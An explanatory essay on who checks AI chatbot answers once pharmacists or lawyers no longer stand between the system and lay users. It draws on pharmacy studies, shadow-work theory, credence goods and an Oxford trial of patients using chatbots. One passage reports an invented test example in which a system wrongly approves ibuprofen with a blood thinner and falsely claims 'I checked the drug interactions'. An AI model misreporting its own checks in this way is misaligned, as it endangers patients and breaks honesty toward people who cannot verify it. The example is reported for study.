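# Who Checks AI Answers When No Human Expert Stands Between the System and the User

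## What human intermediaries do, and three ways they are removed

An intermediary is a person who selects, checks or adapts information or decisions before they reach the people they affect. Pharmacists, solicitors, tax advisers, travel agents and editors do this work. Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs, programs that learn from huge collections of text how to produce more of it) now answer many of the same questions directly, as do the AI summaries at the top of search results. An end user is someone who receives the AI's answer and acts on it for their own purposes, without professional training in the matter. By this definition, a patient who asks a chatbot at home is an end user and a doctor who asks about a patient is not, although doctors also make mistakes with these tools.

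When a human intermediary is removed, software takes over some of the work, users do some of it themselves as shadow work (unpaid work that customers do to complete a service), and nobody does the rest. How the work splits depends on what the intermediary did.

### A question at the pharmacy counter

A patient who had taken ibuprofen in the morning asked how long to wait before starting naproxen. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) includes this real question, from a collection called K-QA, among 200 patient questions for testing medical AI. It comes with two warnings: any answer about timing amounts to dosing advice, and both medicines are non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), a family of painkillers that people should not normally take together.

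A pharmacist who does the job well would start by asking the patient some questions in return. The Dutch scheme in *Using simulated patient methodology to assess sick day guidance in community pharmacy* sends mystery shoppers into pharmacies to score staff on five standard questions: who the medicine is for, what the symptoms are, how long they have lasted, what the person has already done about them, and what medicines they take. Suppose the last question reveals that the patient also takes furosemide, a drug that makes the body shed water, often prescribed for heart failure. NSAIDs can weaken furosemide's effect, and the combination is harder on the kidneys. The right answer is then a different painkiller or a call to the doctor, rather than the number of hours the patient asked for.

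The pharmacist did six jobs in that exchange. They drew out a fact that the customer had no reason to think relevant. They picked two sentences to pass on from the pages about naproxen in a reference work. They checked the combination before speaking. They fitted the advice to the customer's heart health and the tablets the customer had at home. They listened for danger signs such as black stools, which can mean bleeding in the gut and call for a doctor. They are also accountable if the advice turns out to be wrong.

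Checking can be physical. A patient writing for the trade publication DHInsights had doubts about some pills from a neighbourhood pharmacy. The pharmacist looked at the pills, read the label, then fetched the bottle they had come from and shook a few into the lid to compare.

Of the six things intermediaries do, answering for mistakes is the least visible at the counter. Trincado-Munoz, Cordasco and Vorley (2024), in *The dark side of AI in professional services*, argue that clients need this because they know far less than the professional and cannot judge the quality of the service. Professionals therefore owe them a duty of loyalty (to pursue the client's aims) and a duty of care (to do the work properly). In the authors' view, the threat of a lawsuit is not enough on its own, and professionals earn much of their clients' trust through training, codes of conduct and professional culture.

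### The same question, typed into a chatbot

Chatbots are mostly right on general facts about medicines. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* tested Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini on four common patient questions about 20 cancer drugs, and compared the statements in each answer with a specialist centre's fact sheets. Accuracy averaged 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini. Software can evidently take over the filtering and a fair share of the checking.

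The customer's furosemide is a harder problem because the question doesn't mention it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous questions, which have several readings, from underspecified ones, which are clear but leave out something the answer depends on. Unlike ambiguity, which tends to show in the wording, a missing fact leaves no sign in the question. Users rarely know that the model lacks it, and the model can answer confidently by assuming, without saying so, that the user takes no other medicines or has healthy kidneys. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) makes a similar point about patients, who depend on the system to ask when they cannot tell whether an answer is complete or what else would change it.

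Older models seldom asked users to clarify ambiguous questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten of these models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 general-knowledge questions, more than half of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. When simply asked to answer, they typically did so more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suspect that models learn not to express uncertainty in training because human raters reward replies that look helpful.

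Newer models are much better at the underlying judgement, at least under test conditions. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tests them using the points scores that doctors use. One of these, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke; two points or more means high risk. When some facts are missing, let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals still possible, and θ the threshold. The case is determinable if S_min ≥ θ or S_max < θ, and undeterminable otherwise. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so no further fact can change the result. A patient with high blood pressure, no heart failure and no diabetes, whose age and stroke history are unknown, could score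 anything from 1 to 4, so someone has to ask for more information.

The models saw pairs of cases and had to pick the determinable one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 34% of pairs wrong with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and under 2% with reasoning at the highest setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42.5% to 12.5%. Even with reasoning on, Opus 4.5's errors rose to 23% when the researchers added a relevant but indecisive fact to the undeterminable case (GPT-5.5's rose only to 5%, which may be chance). A patient who mentions several true and relevant things may therefore get a firm answer even though the deciding fact is missing. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers told the models that one case in each pair lacked information, and a chatbot asked the naproxen question gets no such hint.

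The same limit applies to fitting advice to the person. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), extra medical and procedural context reduced the errors of all seven models tested but did not eliminate them. MIND, a psychiatry chatbot, generally could not answer questions about drug interactions. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), its developers call it appropriate to defer these questions to a clinician, because most of them depend heavily on context.

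*Who judges the judges?* (2026) includes an example of the opposite failing, invented to test monitoring software. A patient asks about taking ibuprofen with an anticoagulant (a blood thinner), and the system answers with a plain yes and adds, "I checked the drug interactions". The advice is dangerous, and the patient cannot tell whether the system checked anything.

### Gone, sampling, or signing without reading

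Verification means checking whether a particular answer is right before relying on it, as a pharmacist does by looking up furosemide before answering. Oversight means watching how a system behaves, with the knowledge and power to correct or stop it, as a chief pharmacist does by reviewing the month's errors and changing the procedure. An organisation that removes the human intermediary can lose either or both, depending on how it does so.

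In the simplest case, there is no intermediary. Someone asks a chatbot about naproxen, reads the answer and takes the tablet. The user does any checking. This is common. In *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the American health policy organisation KFF, 42% of those who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a professional. Among those who had asked about their mental health, 58% did not.

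A person can also move from checking every case to checking samples. Suppose a pharmacy chain lets a chatbot answer 5,000 customers a week, one answer in a hundred is wrong, and a pharmacist reads 100 of the transcripts. On average, the pharmacist will see one of the 50 wrong answers. Over a few months, that may be enough to find and fix a recurring fault, so some oversight remains. But only the customers themselves can check the other 49 answers when they receive them. Utah's pilot schemes for AI prescription renewals also move doctors toward checking samples.

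A human intermediary can also stay in place but approve the AI's output without examining it. Trincado-Munoz and colleagues mention two New York lawyers who were fined for filing a brief with six court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The brief carried a lawyer's signature, but evidently nobody had looked the cases up. Of the three kinds of removal, this is the hardest for an end user to detect, because nothing looks different from the outside.

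### What the user would otherwise have had

Professionals approved things without checking them long before AI, and pharmacies are a good place to observe this. *Evaluation of community pharmacists’ knowledge and real-world practices in drug interaction management* (Alhazmi, Alghuthmi and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a written test given to 356 pharmacists in western Saudi Arabia. The test included four risky drug pairs, such as ibuprofen with furosemide, and between 63% and 69% of the pharmacists chose the correct description of each interaction. People posing as patients then made 134 unannounced visits to pharmacies and asked for one of the same pairs. Only about 15% of pharmacists noticed the interaction. In more than 80% of cases, they handed over the medicines without asking questions or consulting a reference, and most visits lasted less than a minute. The study used a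 convenience sample from one region, but the gap between the test results and what pharmacists did during the visits is too wide for ignorance to explain.

*Self-care counselling for gastrointestinal symptoms in community pharmacies* (Daoud, Alhanouti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well pharmacy staff in Sweden draw out facts that customers don't volunteer. Two pharmacy students sought advice at 50 pharmacies in Gothenburg, one for a father with heartburn and one for a mother with constipation. Both parents had symptoms that called for a doctor, but the students gave the details only when staff asked for them. Of 100 counsellors, 24 referred the customer to a doctor immediately. None asked about weight loss. All three counsellors who asked five or more of the recommended questions made an immediate referral, while none of the ten who asked no recommended questions did. Staff in Sweden can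 qualify for this role with about 17 hours of online training, so checks by a person can vary widely.

Neither study put its cases to a chatbot, so neither shows whether a pharmacist or a chatbot does better. Both suggest that the careful pharmacist in the naproxen example is a poor standard for comparison. In *A qualitative non-participant observational study of non-prescription counseling in community pharmacies*, a Norwegian team watched 275 encounters and found full compliance with the national counselling standard in 14.6% of them. Many customers don't consult the pharmacist at all. In *An Exploratory Study of Over-the-Counter Medication Counseling Topics in Community Pharmacies*, only 32 of 144 people did so when choosing a remedy for symptoms the researchers had assigned them.

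Intermediaries also cost money and are not always available. In the KFF poll, 19% of people who used AI for health information said the cost of seeing a professional was a major reason, and 18% cited the lack of a regular doctor or an available appointment. Among those with incomes under $40,000, the shares were 32% and 25%. Some questions never reach a professional. The patients in *More than Decision Support* (2026) asked a chatbot questions that they found embarrassing, had forgotten in a rushed appointment, or expected a clinician to dismiss as trivial, such as whether one of them could do housework after surgery. In a Gallup poll reported by Fortune (2026), only about a third of the Americans who had sought financial advice went to a professional adviser, while 73% relied on their own internet research.

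The fair comparison, then, is with what the user would otherwise have had, which one survey comes close to measuring. For West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), Gallup asked people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days whether its advice had led them to skip a provider they would otherwise have seen. Fourteen per cent said yes, and 84% had still seen a provider. The 14% is rough, because people are unreliable judges of what they would have done, but it is far below KFF's 42%, probably in part because many of those who did not follow up would not have gone to a doctor anyway.

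Someone who had no adviser before can still end up worse off from using a chatbot. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), the economist David Autor argues that information is merely an input to decision-making, and that tools are useless or hazardous to people without the training to use them. His example is the nail gun, which saves a roofer time but is dangerous for a home hobbyist. Autor was writing about workers, and the comparison is inexact for a patient whose alternative to the chatbot is a packet leaflet and a guess. Whether the chatbot is better than that alternative depends on how often it is wrong and whether the patient can tell.

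### How many people ask AI directly

About half of American adults (49%) now use chatbots, and 24% do so daily, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center. In 2024 the share was 33%, on a slightly different question. The commonest use is searching for information, at 42% of all adults. A second Pew survey, by Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, looked at health alone. Estimates for health vary with the wording:

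| Survey | Fieldwork | Use of AI | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Health | Oct–Dec 2025 | Ever, for health information or advice | 25% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Feb 2026 | Ever, for medical advice | 20% |
| KFF | Feb–Mar 2026 | In the past year, for health information | 32% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | Ever, for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

These figures do not establish a trend. A question that lists eight reasons will include people who would not say they were seeking medical advice. Some of the reasons do match the pharmacist's six jobs. Among adults, 25% use chatbots to find out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor, which matches the pharmacist's job of spotting danger signs. In the West Health survey, 46% of people who had recently used AI for health had asked about the side effects of medicines.

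Lack of access explains only part of this. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, against 28% of lower-income adults, and that graduates do so nearly twice as often as people with no more than a high-school education. Many of these users have a doctor and ask the chatbot as well. Semafor reported that in the Gallup poll, a quarter of respondents under 46 had used AI for financial guidance, compared with 7% of baby boomers.

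Many people also get AI answers without opening a chatbot. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they had.

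## Checking as unpaid work passed to the customer

When a pharmacist stops looking up drug combinations, the patient may start doing it, or no one may do it. People who say that AI turns customers into unpaid checkers usually call this "shadow work," a term whose inventor meant something broader than most of them do.

### Illich's eggs and Lambert's checkout

The Austrian philosopher and social critic Ivan Illich used the term "shadow work" for unpaid work that an industrial economy needs alongside its paid work. In *Shadow-Work*, Illich (1980) lists most housework, shopping, commuting, cramming for exams and complying with bureaucrats. Shadow work differs from wage labour because it is unpaid, and from subsistence work because it serves the economy of jobs and bought goods rather than letting a household provide for itself.

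Illich's *Gender* (1982) defines shadow work more clearly, as the labour by which a consumer turns a purchased commodity into something usable. A modern housewife buys eggs, drives them home, takes the lift to the seventh floor and fries them on a stove. Her grandmother fetched eggs from the coop and cooked them in lard she had rendered herself, over wood her children had gathered. Only the housewife is doing shadow work, because she is finishing a product she bought.

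This definition does not require that anyone was ever paid to do the work. Craig Lambert, a former deputy editor of Harvard Magazine, made earlier paid work central to the idea. In a 2011 New York Times column, he described seeing a law firm partner scan and bag her own groceries, and gave petrol pumps, airport kiosks and holiday planning as further examples. In an interview for Publishers Weekly's *Working for Free* (2015), he defined shadow work as the unpaid jobs people do on behalf of businesses and organisations, often without noticing that somebody else used to do them.

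A blog about Illich objected. New Scare City, in *Shadow Work in the NYTimes* (2011), reprinted the column with the complaint that Illich saw shadow work as a burden on everyone in industrial society and did not worry about lost jobs. This is only half right. Illich did expect automation to shrink paid employment, and to fill the shops with goods that needed more unpaid toil from the buyer. (He also expected the productive worker to be the exception by 2000, which has aged badly unless most jobs are make-work.)

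The two meanings of shadow work apply differently to chatbots. Suppose a tenant who would never have paid for a lawyer asks a chatbot about a rent increase. If she has to check the answer before she can use it, she is doing shadow work by Illich's definition but not by Lambert's, because she isn't taking over anyone's job.

Illich also criticized intermediaries. He thought that doctors and teachers create shadow work by defining people as clients and then requiring them to consume the service. *Gender* distinguishes shadow work from disintermediation, a banking term for savers withdrawing their money to invest it themselves, which the writer Paul Hawken had extended to people who bypass specialists of all kinds. The tenant bypasses the lawyer, but she also takes on shadow work with the answer she gets instead.

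### Housework, co-production and administrative burden

Illich treated housework as the typical case of shadow work, but he insisted that men do shadow work too, for instance when they commute. Invisible labour is a wider term for work that goes unnoticed, whether paid or unpaid. It includes the work of people who are paid to label training data for chatbots.

Co-production is the part of a service that only the customer can supply. A patient who tells the pharmacist about her furosemide is co-producing the advice, since the pharmacist could not otherwise know about it. Lambert's remarks on tax distinguish co-production from shadow work. A taxpayer who hires a preparer still has to bring the paperwork, which is co-production. Filling in the form is work the preparer could do, so it is shadow work when the taxpayer does it.

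The closest related concept is administrative burden, which describes the burdens people face when dealing with the state. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) divide it into three parts in *Administrative Burden*. Learning costs come from finding out that a programme exists and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs come from forms and documents. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and loss of autonomy, and can arise without any work. In one survey they cite, 27% of people who were probably eligible for food stamps but did not receive them said they would not apply, and many disliked the thought of being seen using them. Martin, Delaney and Doyle extend the reasoning beyond government, to switching insurers and returning goods.

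A chatbot lowers some of these costs. It can tell a parent that a tax credit exists, and a person may find it easier to ask software than to ask a welfare office. But it also adds a learning cost, because the person has to find out whether the answer is right. Moynihan and colleagues argue that governments often choose how to split the burden between themselves and citizens, and that few people notice when the split changes. A company makes a similar choice when it decides whether to pay for checking or leave it to its customers.

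### Scanning the milk and testing the milk

Four everyday tasks show how far the idea of shadow work stretches.

| Task | Who did it before | What the customer does | If the customer skips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checkout | Cashier and bagger | Scans and bags | The shopping stays unpaid for |
| Booking travel | Travel agent | Searches, compares, books | No trip, or a dearer one |
| Tax return | Often the taxpayer | Gathers records, fills in the form | The tax authority may send a penalty |
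| A chatbot's legal answer | Lawyer or adviser, for those who had one | Looks up the law and decides whether it applies | Nothing visible happens |

Lambert's clearest example is self-checkout, where a shop stops paying a cashier and the customer does the cashier's job. The customer takes over only the handling, though, and the dairy still tests the milk she scans.

Filing a tax return fits Lambert's definition less well than he suggests, because many taxpayers never had anyone else to fill in the form. He calls it a job the government has given people. It belongs on Illich's 1980 list, under compliance with bureaucrats, although a tax return is hardly a commodity the taxpayer has bought.

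With the legal answer, the customer has to do the checking that a legal adviser would have done before speaking. Suppose the tenant asks how much notice her landlord must give before raising the rent, and the chatbot answers 30 days. To check this, she has to find the statute, make sure it is the current version, see whether it covers her kind of lease, and find out whether her city has a stricter rule.

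The tenant can also skip all of these checks without realising it, because an unchecked answer reads exactly like a checked one. Travel booking already has a little of this problem. Someone who buys the first ticket they see, without the fare comparison an agent would have made, may never learn that a cheaper one existed. But the traveller knows she has not compared fares, whereas the tenant's answer looks as if somebody has already looked up the law.

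### Does the work really pass to the user?

The claim that checking passes to the customer rests on a short argument:

1. Someone was paid to check the answer.
2. The answer still needs checking.
3. Nobody else now checks it.
4. So either the user checks it or nobody does.

Premise 1 is true less often than it sounds. In the West Health survey, only about one recent user in seven had skipped a provider because of AI's advice. For most of the others, the chatbot's answer was an extra and didn't replace a paid check. Even where a professional was on duty, the check could be nominal, as in most of the Saudi pharmacy visits. If premise 1 fails, so does the claim that somebody passed the work of checking to the user. But she still faces an unchecked answer, so most of the practical worry remains.

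Better models weaken premise 2. If wrong answers are rare and do little harm, checking is not worth the time, and chatbots are already mostly right on general facts about medicines. Greater accuracy does less to resolve the furosemide case. A patient could compare every sentence about naproxen with a reference book and find no error, because the danger comes from taking it with a tablet she never mentioned.

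Premise 3 depends on what counts as checking. Developers test their models before release, and a pharmacy chain may read a sample of transcripts. Both are oversight, but a tenant can't use either to find out whether tonight's answer about her lease is right. A doctor may catch a mistake later if the patient mentions what the chatbot told her. Software can also do some checking, for example by looking up the statute before it answers or by having a second model examine the draft. Better technology is most likely to overturn this premise, because if such checks become good enough, premise 3 is false and the user has no checking left to do.

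If all three hold, the conclusion follows, but the phrase "unpaid work" obscures the fact that checking is optional. A self-checkout customer always has to do the work, whereas a chatbot user can accept an answer without checking it, though she bears the loss from a wrong answer either way. Much of the shadow work that chatbots create may therefore never be done.

The time customers spend checking answers is hard to count. Lambert's column cites a 1998 estimate by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that taxpayers spent six billion hours a year complying with tax rules, which he equates to three million full-time jobs. Comparable figures for the hours consumers spend checking chatbots are hard to find, and figures for employees would be a poor substitute. An accountant who corrects a chatbot's draft at work is paid for that time, and her employer has a reason to measure it because it reduces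 the savings from using the chatbot. Lambert does count some extra tasks at work as shadow work, when employers add them without saying so. But the accountant knows the subject and answers to someone for the result, unlike a tenant checking a chatbot's answer at home.

### When customers stop using the intermediary

An economic model in *Flattening Supply Chains* (Ali, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why customers leave an intermediary. The intermediary, such as an artist who sells through an online platform, makes something once and supplies it to many consumers. The consumers can instead use the same technology to make their own version. The model is about creative content, but this choice resembles the one between an adviser and a chatbot.

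Making something of quality w costs ν × g(w), where g rises ever more steeply with quality and ν falls as technology improves. Consumers who go direct choose the quality that gives them the largest net benefit, w − ν × g(w). Call that largest benefit D. Consumers who use the intermediary pay a fixed fee α, so they stay only if the quality on offer is at least α + D. The intermediary pays for production once and collects the fee from all C consumers, and therefore survives only if

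ν × g(α + D) ≤ α × C.

For illustration, let g(w) = w², with a fee of 1 and ten consumers, so that the intermediary's revenue is 10:

| Cost ν | Quality if consumers go direct | Their net benefit, D | Quality the intermediary must offer | Cost of offering it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 1.025 | 10.5 | Leaves |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.6 | Stays |
| 0.01 | 50 | 25 | 26 | 6.8 | Stays |
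| 0.005 | 100 | 50 | 51 | 13.0 | Leaves |

The intermediary survives only when production costs are moderate. If production is very expensive, the fees cannot fund anything worth buying. If production is very cheap, consumers do so well on their own that the intermediary cannot afford to match them.

In the model, consumers are exactly as well off with the intermediary as without, because it offers just enough quality to retain them and keeps the whole gain from producing once for everybody. Quality jumps when falling costs drive the intermediary out. In the example, at a cost of 0.01, consumers get quality 26 from the intermediary, although they would have made quality 50 for themselves.

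Advice differs from this set-up in two ways that have opposite effects on the intermediary. A pharmacist has to check each customer's medicines separately, and Ali and colleagues find that such per-customer costs narrow the range in which the intermediary survives. If each extra customer adds half the original production cost, ten customers give the intermediary only the advantage of 2.5. But many advisers set their own fees, and in a version of the model where the fee rises in proportion to quality, cheaper technology no longer drives the intermediary out, provided there are enough customers.

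The model also has no checking step. Its consumers know the quality of what they make, whereas someone who acts on legal or medical advice often cannot judge it even afterwards (economists call this a credence good). The cost ν includes the human labour that remains when people use the technology, and Ali and colleagues show that if this labour stays expensive enough, even free technology will not push the intermediary out at the cheap end. Checking could count as such labour. The model assumes that this labour costs the intermediary and the consumer the same, but the tenant would need far longer to check an answer than a lawyer would, and if she counted those hours she might well stay with the lawyer. If she skips the check without noticing, she acts as though it took no time and leaves the lawyer sooner than she otherwise would. The result that consumers are no worse off for going direct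 then no longer applies to her.

### What users gain, and who is able to check

The obvious objection is that most people like self-service. The interviewer in The Billfold's *A Conversation With Craig Lambert, Author of ‘Shadow Work’* (2015) doubted that life was better, or even easier, before people booked their own flights and deposited their own cheques. Lambert concedes that self-service can save time, increase autonomy and teach people new skills. He also mentions the "Ikea effect", the finding that people value furniture more when they have helped to assemble it. If the effect carries over to chatbots, someone who has spent half an hour prompting one for an answer may trust that answer more than they should.

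With advice, the user can gain much more than a shorter queue. A tenant with no lawyer gets an answer at midnight, in plain words, for little or no money. Research on administrative burden suggests that this kind of help matters. Moynihan and colleagues cite surveys on the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American benefit for low-paid workers, which found that 43% of eligible people had never heard of it and 33% wrongly believed they did not qualify. When the IRS wrote to people who seemed eligible but had not claimed the credit, take-up among them rose by 41%. In another experiment, low-income students who received information about suitable colleges and their real costs, along with vouchers for free applications, were 46% more likely to attend a selective college.

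The people who received those letters and packs had little need to check them, because someone who knew the rules had already done it. A chatbot can reach far more people, on any subject, but with no guarantee that such a person has checked its answers. If it wrongly tells a parent that she earns too much for the credit, she joins the 33% and probably never finds out that the answer was wrong.

How much this matters depends on who is asking. Lambert's lawyer at the checkout gives up more valuable time than anyone else in the queue, but she can scan groceries as well as they can. Her legal knowledge does help her check AI answers about the law. She could test an answer about tenancy law in a few minutes, while the cashier whose job she was doing might need an evening and still not be sure.

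Illness and poverty make checking even harder. *Human Capital and Administrative Burden* (Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues, 2019) describes a catch-22 in claiming state benefits. Scarcity, health problems and cognitive decline in old age make people more likely to need help, but also reduce the mental resources they need to apply for it. The paper is about dealing with the state, but a patient in pain faces the same problem when she has to decide whether a chatbot is right about her tablets.

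Language also affects who can check an answer. A tenant who reads little English can ask a chatbot her question in Spanish or Vietnamese and get a fluent reply, which is a real improvement on a law office where nobody speaks her language. But the statute that would confirm the reply may exist only in English. If she asks the chatbot to translate it, she is relying on the system she wanted to check.

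For now, better-off people and graduates use chatbots for health the most, and they are not the people least able to check the answers. But poorer users who ask AI because they cannot afford a professional have the most to gain from a correct answer and the fewest ways to find out when it is wrong.

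## Whether a lay user can judge an answer

Most people can tell whether a chatbot has shortened a letter well, but few can tell whether it has identified a rash correctly. Economists classify goods by when buyers find out how good they are, and these categories help show which AI answers users can check on their own.

### Tinned tuna and the appendix

Phillip Nelson (1970), in *Information and Consumer Behavior*, separated goods that shoppers can judge before they buy (search goods) from goods they can judge only by using them (experience goods). A shopper can try on a dress before buying it, but she has to buy a tin of tuna and eat some to learn whether she likes it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, which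 the patient needs only if the organ is diseased. She feels the same afterwards whether it was or not.

AI answers fall into all three categories. A user who asks a chatbot to shorten her own letter can judge the result by reading it. A cake recipe is an experience good, because she has to bake the cake to find out whether the recipe is good. So is a small program to rename her holiday photos, which she can judge by running it. A diagnosis is a credence good for most people. If a chatbot attributes a week of headaches to stress and the headaches stop, the user still doesn't know whether stress was the cause.

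Trying out an answer can also reveal some of its qualities but not others. Code that runs perfectly may leave a password where strangers can read it. Home-bottled green beans may taste fine even if following the recipe didn't get them hot enough to kill the spores that cause botulism.

How much a user learns from trying an answer depends on how differently right and wrong answers turn out. Suppose she starts by thinking that an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, follows it, and all goes well. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it was right is now

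P(goes well | right) ÷ [P(goes well | right) + P(goes well | wrong)].

In an invented example, correct code runs properly 99% of the time and faulty code 20% of the time, so a successful run raises a user's confidence that the code is correct from 50% to 83%. If 95% of headaches clear up after good advice and 90% after bad advice, recovery raises her confidence in the advice from 50% to only 51%. She could follow bad advice about headaches for years and usually be satisfied with it.

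Users are also more likely to discover some errors in medical advice than others. If a chatbot wrongly sends a user to hospital, a doctor there will probably correct the mistake, but if it wrongly tells her to stay at home, nobody examines her and she learns of the mistake only if she gets worse. Some answers are too dangerous to test, such as a claim that a wild mushroom is safe to eat.

Checking answers like these takes the expertise the user lacked when she asked. An answer's category therefore also depends on the user. Advice about a rent increase is close to a credence good for a tenant, but not for a housing lawyer.

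Darby and Karni were mainly worried about fraud, because the mechanic who diagnoses a fault often sells the repair as well. A chatbot's maker has less reason to invent an illness if it doesn't sell operations. But users cannot detect honest mistakes in credence goods either, so they have little reason to abandon a chatbot that makes such mistakes.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well lay people use a chatbot's medical advice. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient in up to two of ten written cases. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The cases included irrelevant details, such as the subject of the student's degree, so participants had to work out what mattered.

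Three doctors revised the cases until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. Participants had to choose a step on the scale and name the conditions behind their choice.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the full text of each case directly, with no participant involved.

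| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models alone averaged 94.9%. Much of the drop in the conversations came from facts that participants left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of chatbot and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added further symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones case did not tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

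In a case of bleeding around the brain, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and sent the second to emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a careful doctor would have asked about, though Bean and colleagues present the case as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages. The first participant could not have seen from the answer that the advice depended on how suddenly the headache began.

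The drop between the conversations and the final answers is closer to a failure of judgement, because the chatbot had already named a relevant condition. At best, about half of the participants who saw a relevant condition included it in their answer.

Participants were poor at picking out the correct conditions from those the chatbots suggested. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Choosing at random from the conditions mentioned would be right about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement added less than five percentage points.

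The scoring makes participants look slightly worse than they were. The researchers asked for all relevant conditions and did not penalise wrong ones, so participants had little reason to leave out doubtful ones. They would have done much better by copying every condition the chatbot mentioned, with a hit in 66–73% of cases. But a real patient cannot act on every possibility at once and has to choose.

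The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, though they still named one in fewer than half of cases. They may have done better partly because many of them ended up on the NHS website, where someone with medical knowledge had checked the text. AI summaries in search results were still uncommon at the time, so a control group today might search with AI too.

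The chatbots made no measurable difference to how often participants chose the right place to go for help. Across all four groups, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing and 56.3% for the models alone. Every group tended to underestimate how serious the case was, which is the kind of mistake a doctor is least likely to get the chance to correct.

Participants had some sense of when they were right, since they were more confident when their answers were correct. But GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at deciding where to go. Like the headache sufferers, they had no way to learn from experience how well they had done.

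Some errors were visible without medical knowledge. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended that someone in the UK call both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, the user steered it back to the right answer. Another participant held back a symptom and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions, a check that needs no training. Two others seem to have treated the chatbot like a person. One of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident", which may reflect automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search and judgement.

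Professional training may not solve the selection problem either. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. The participants in the Oxford trial were also role-playing. A real patient can feel where it hurts and has more reason to be careful, but may be frightened or in too much pain to think clearly.

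### Whether newer models would change the result

Participants used the three chatbots, all from 2024, between August and October of that year. Much stronger models have since replaced them, but a comparable trial of lay users with 2026 models is hard to find. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a research review, found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care. The surveys and experiments among them mostly measured what people intended to do with a chatbot's advice and seldom measured what they did.

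Many more studies test models on their own. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three recent chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5's advice on how urgently to seek care was right or acceptable in 88.7% of 150 answers. On high-risk questions, it advised too little urgency in 4 of 50 answers, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

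The Oxford trial gives good reason not to treat such scores as a measure of how well users will do. The chatbots sometimes scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions for which participants using them scored under 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people did. The simulated results also did not predict which cases real people would find hard.

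A better model could still reduce both losses. Follow-up questions, such as whether the headache came on suddenly, would recover some of what users leave out, and recent models are better at detecting when a deciding fact is missing. One clear recommendation, instead of two or three possible conditions, would leave the user with less to decide. She would then get better results without becoming a better judge, because whether she was right would depend on whether the model was.

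Bean and colleagues conclude that developers should test chatbots with real users before releasing them for medical advice, much as drug makers test whether buyers can use a medicine without a doctor.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

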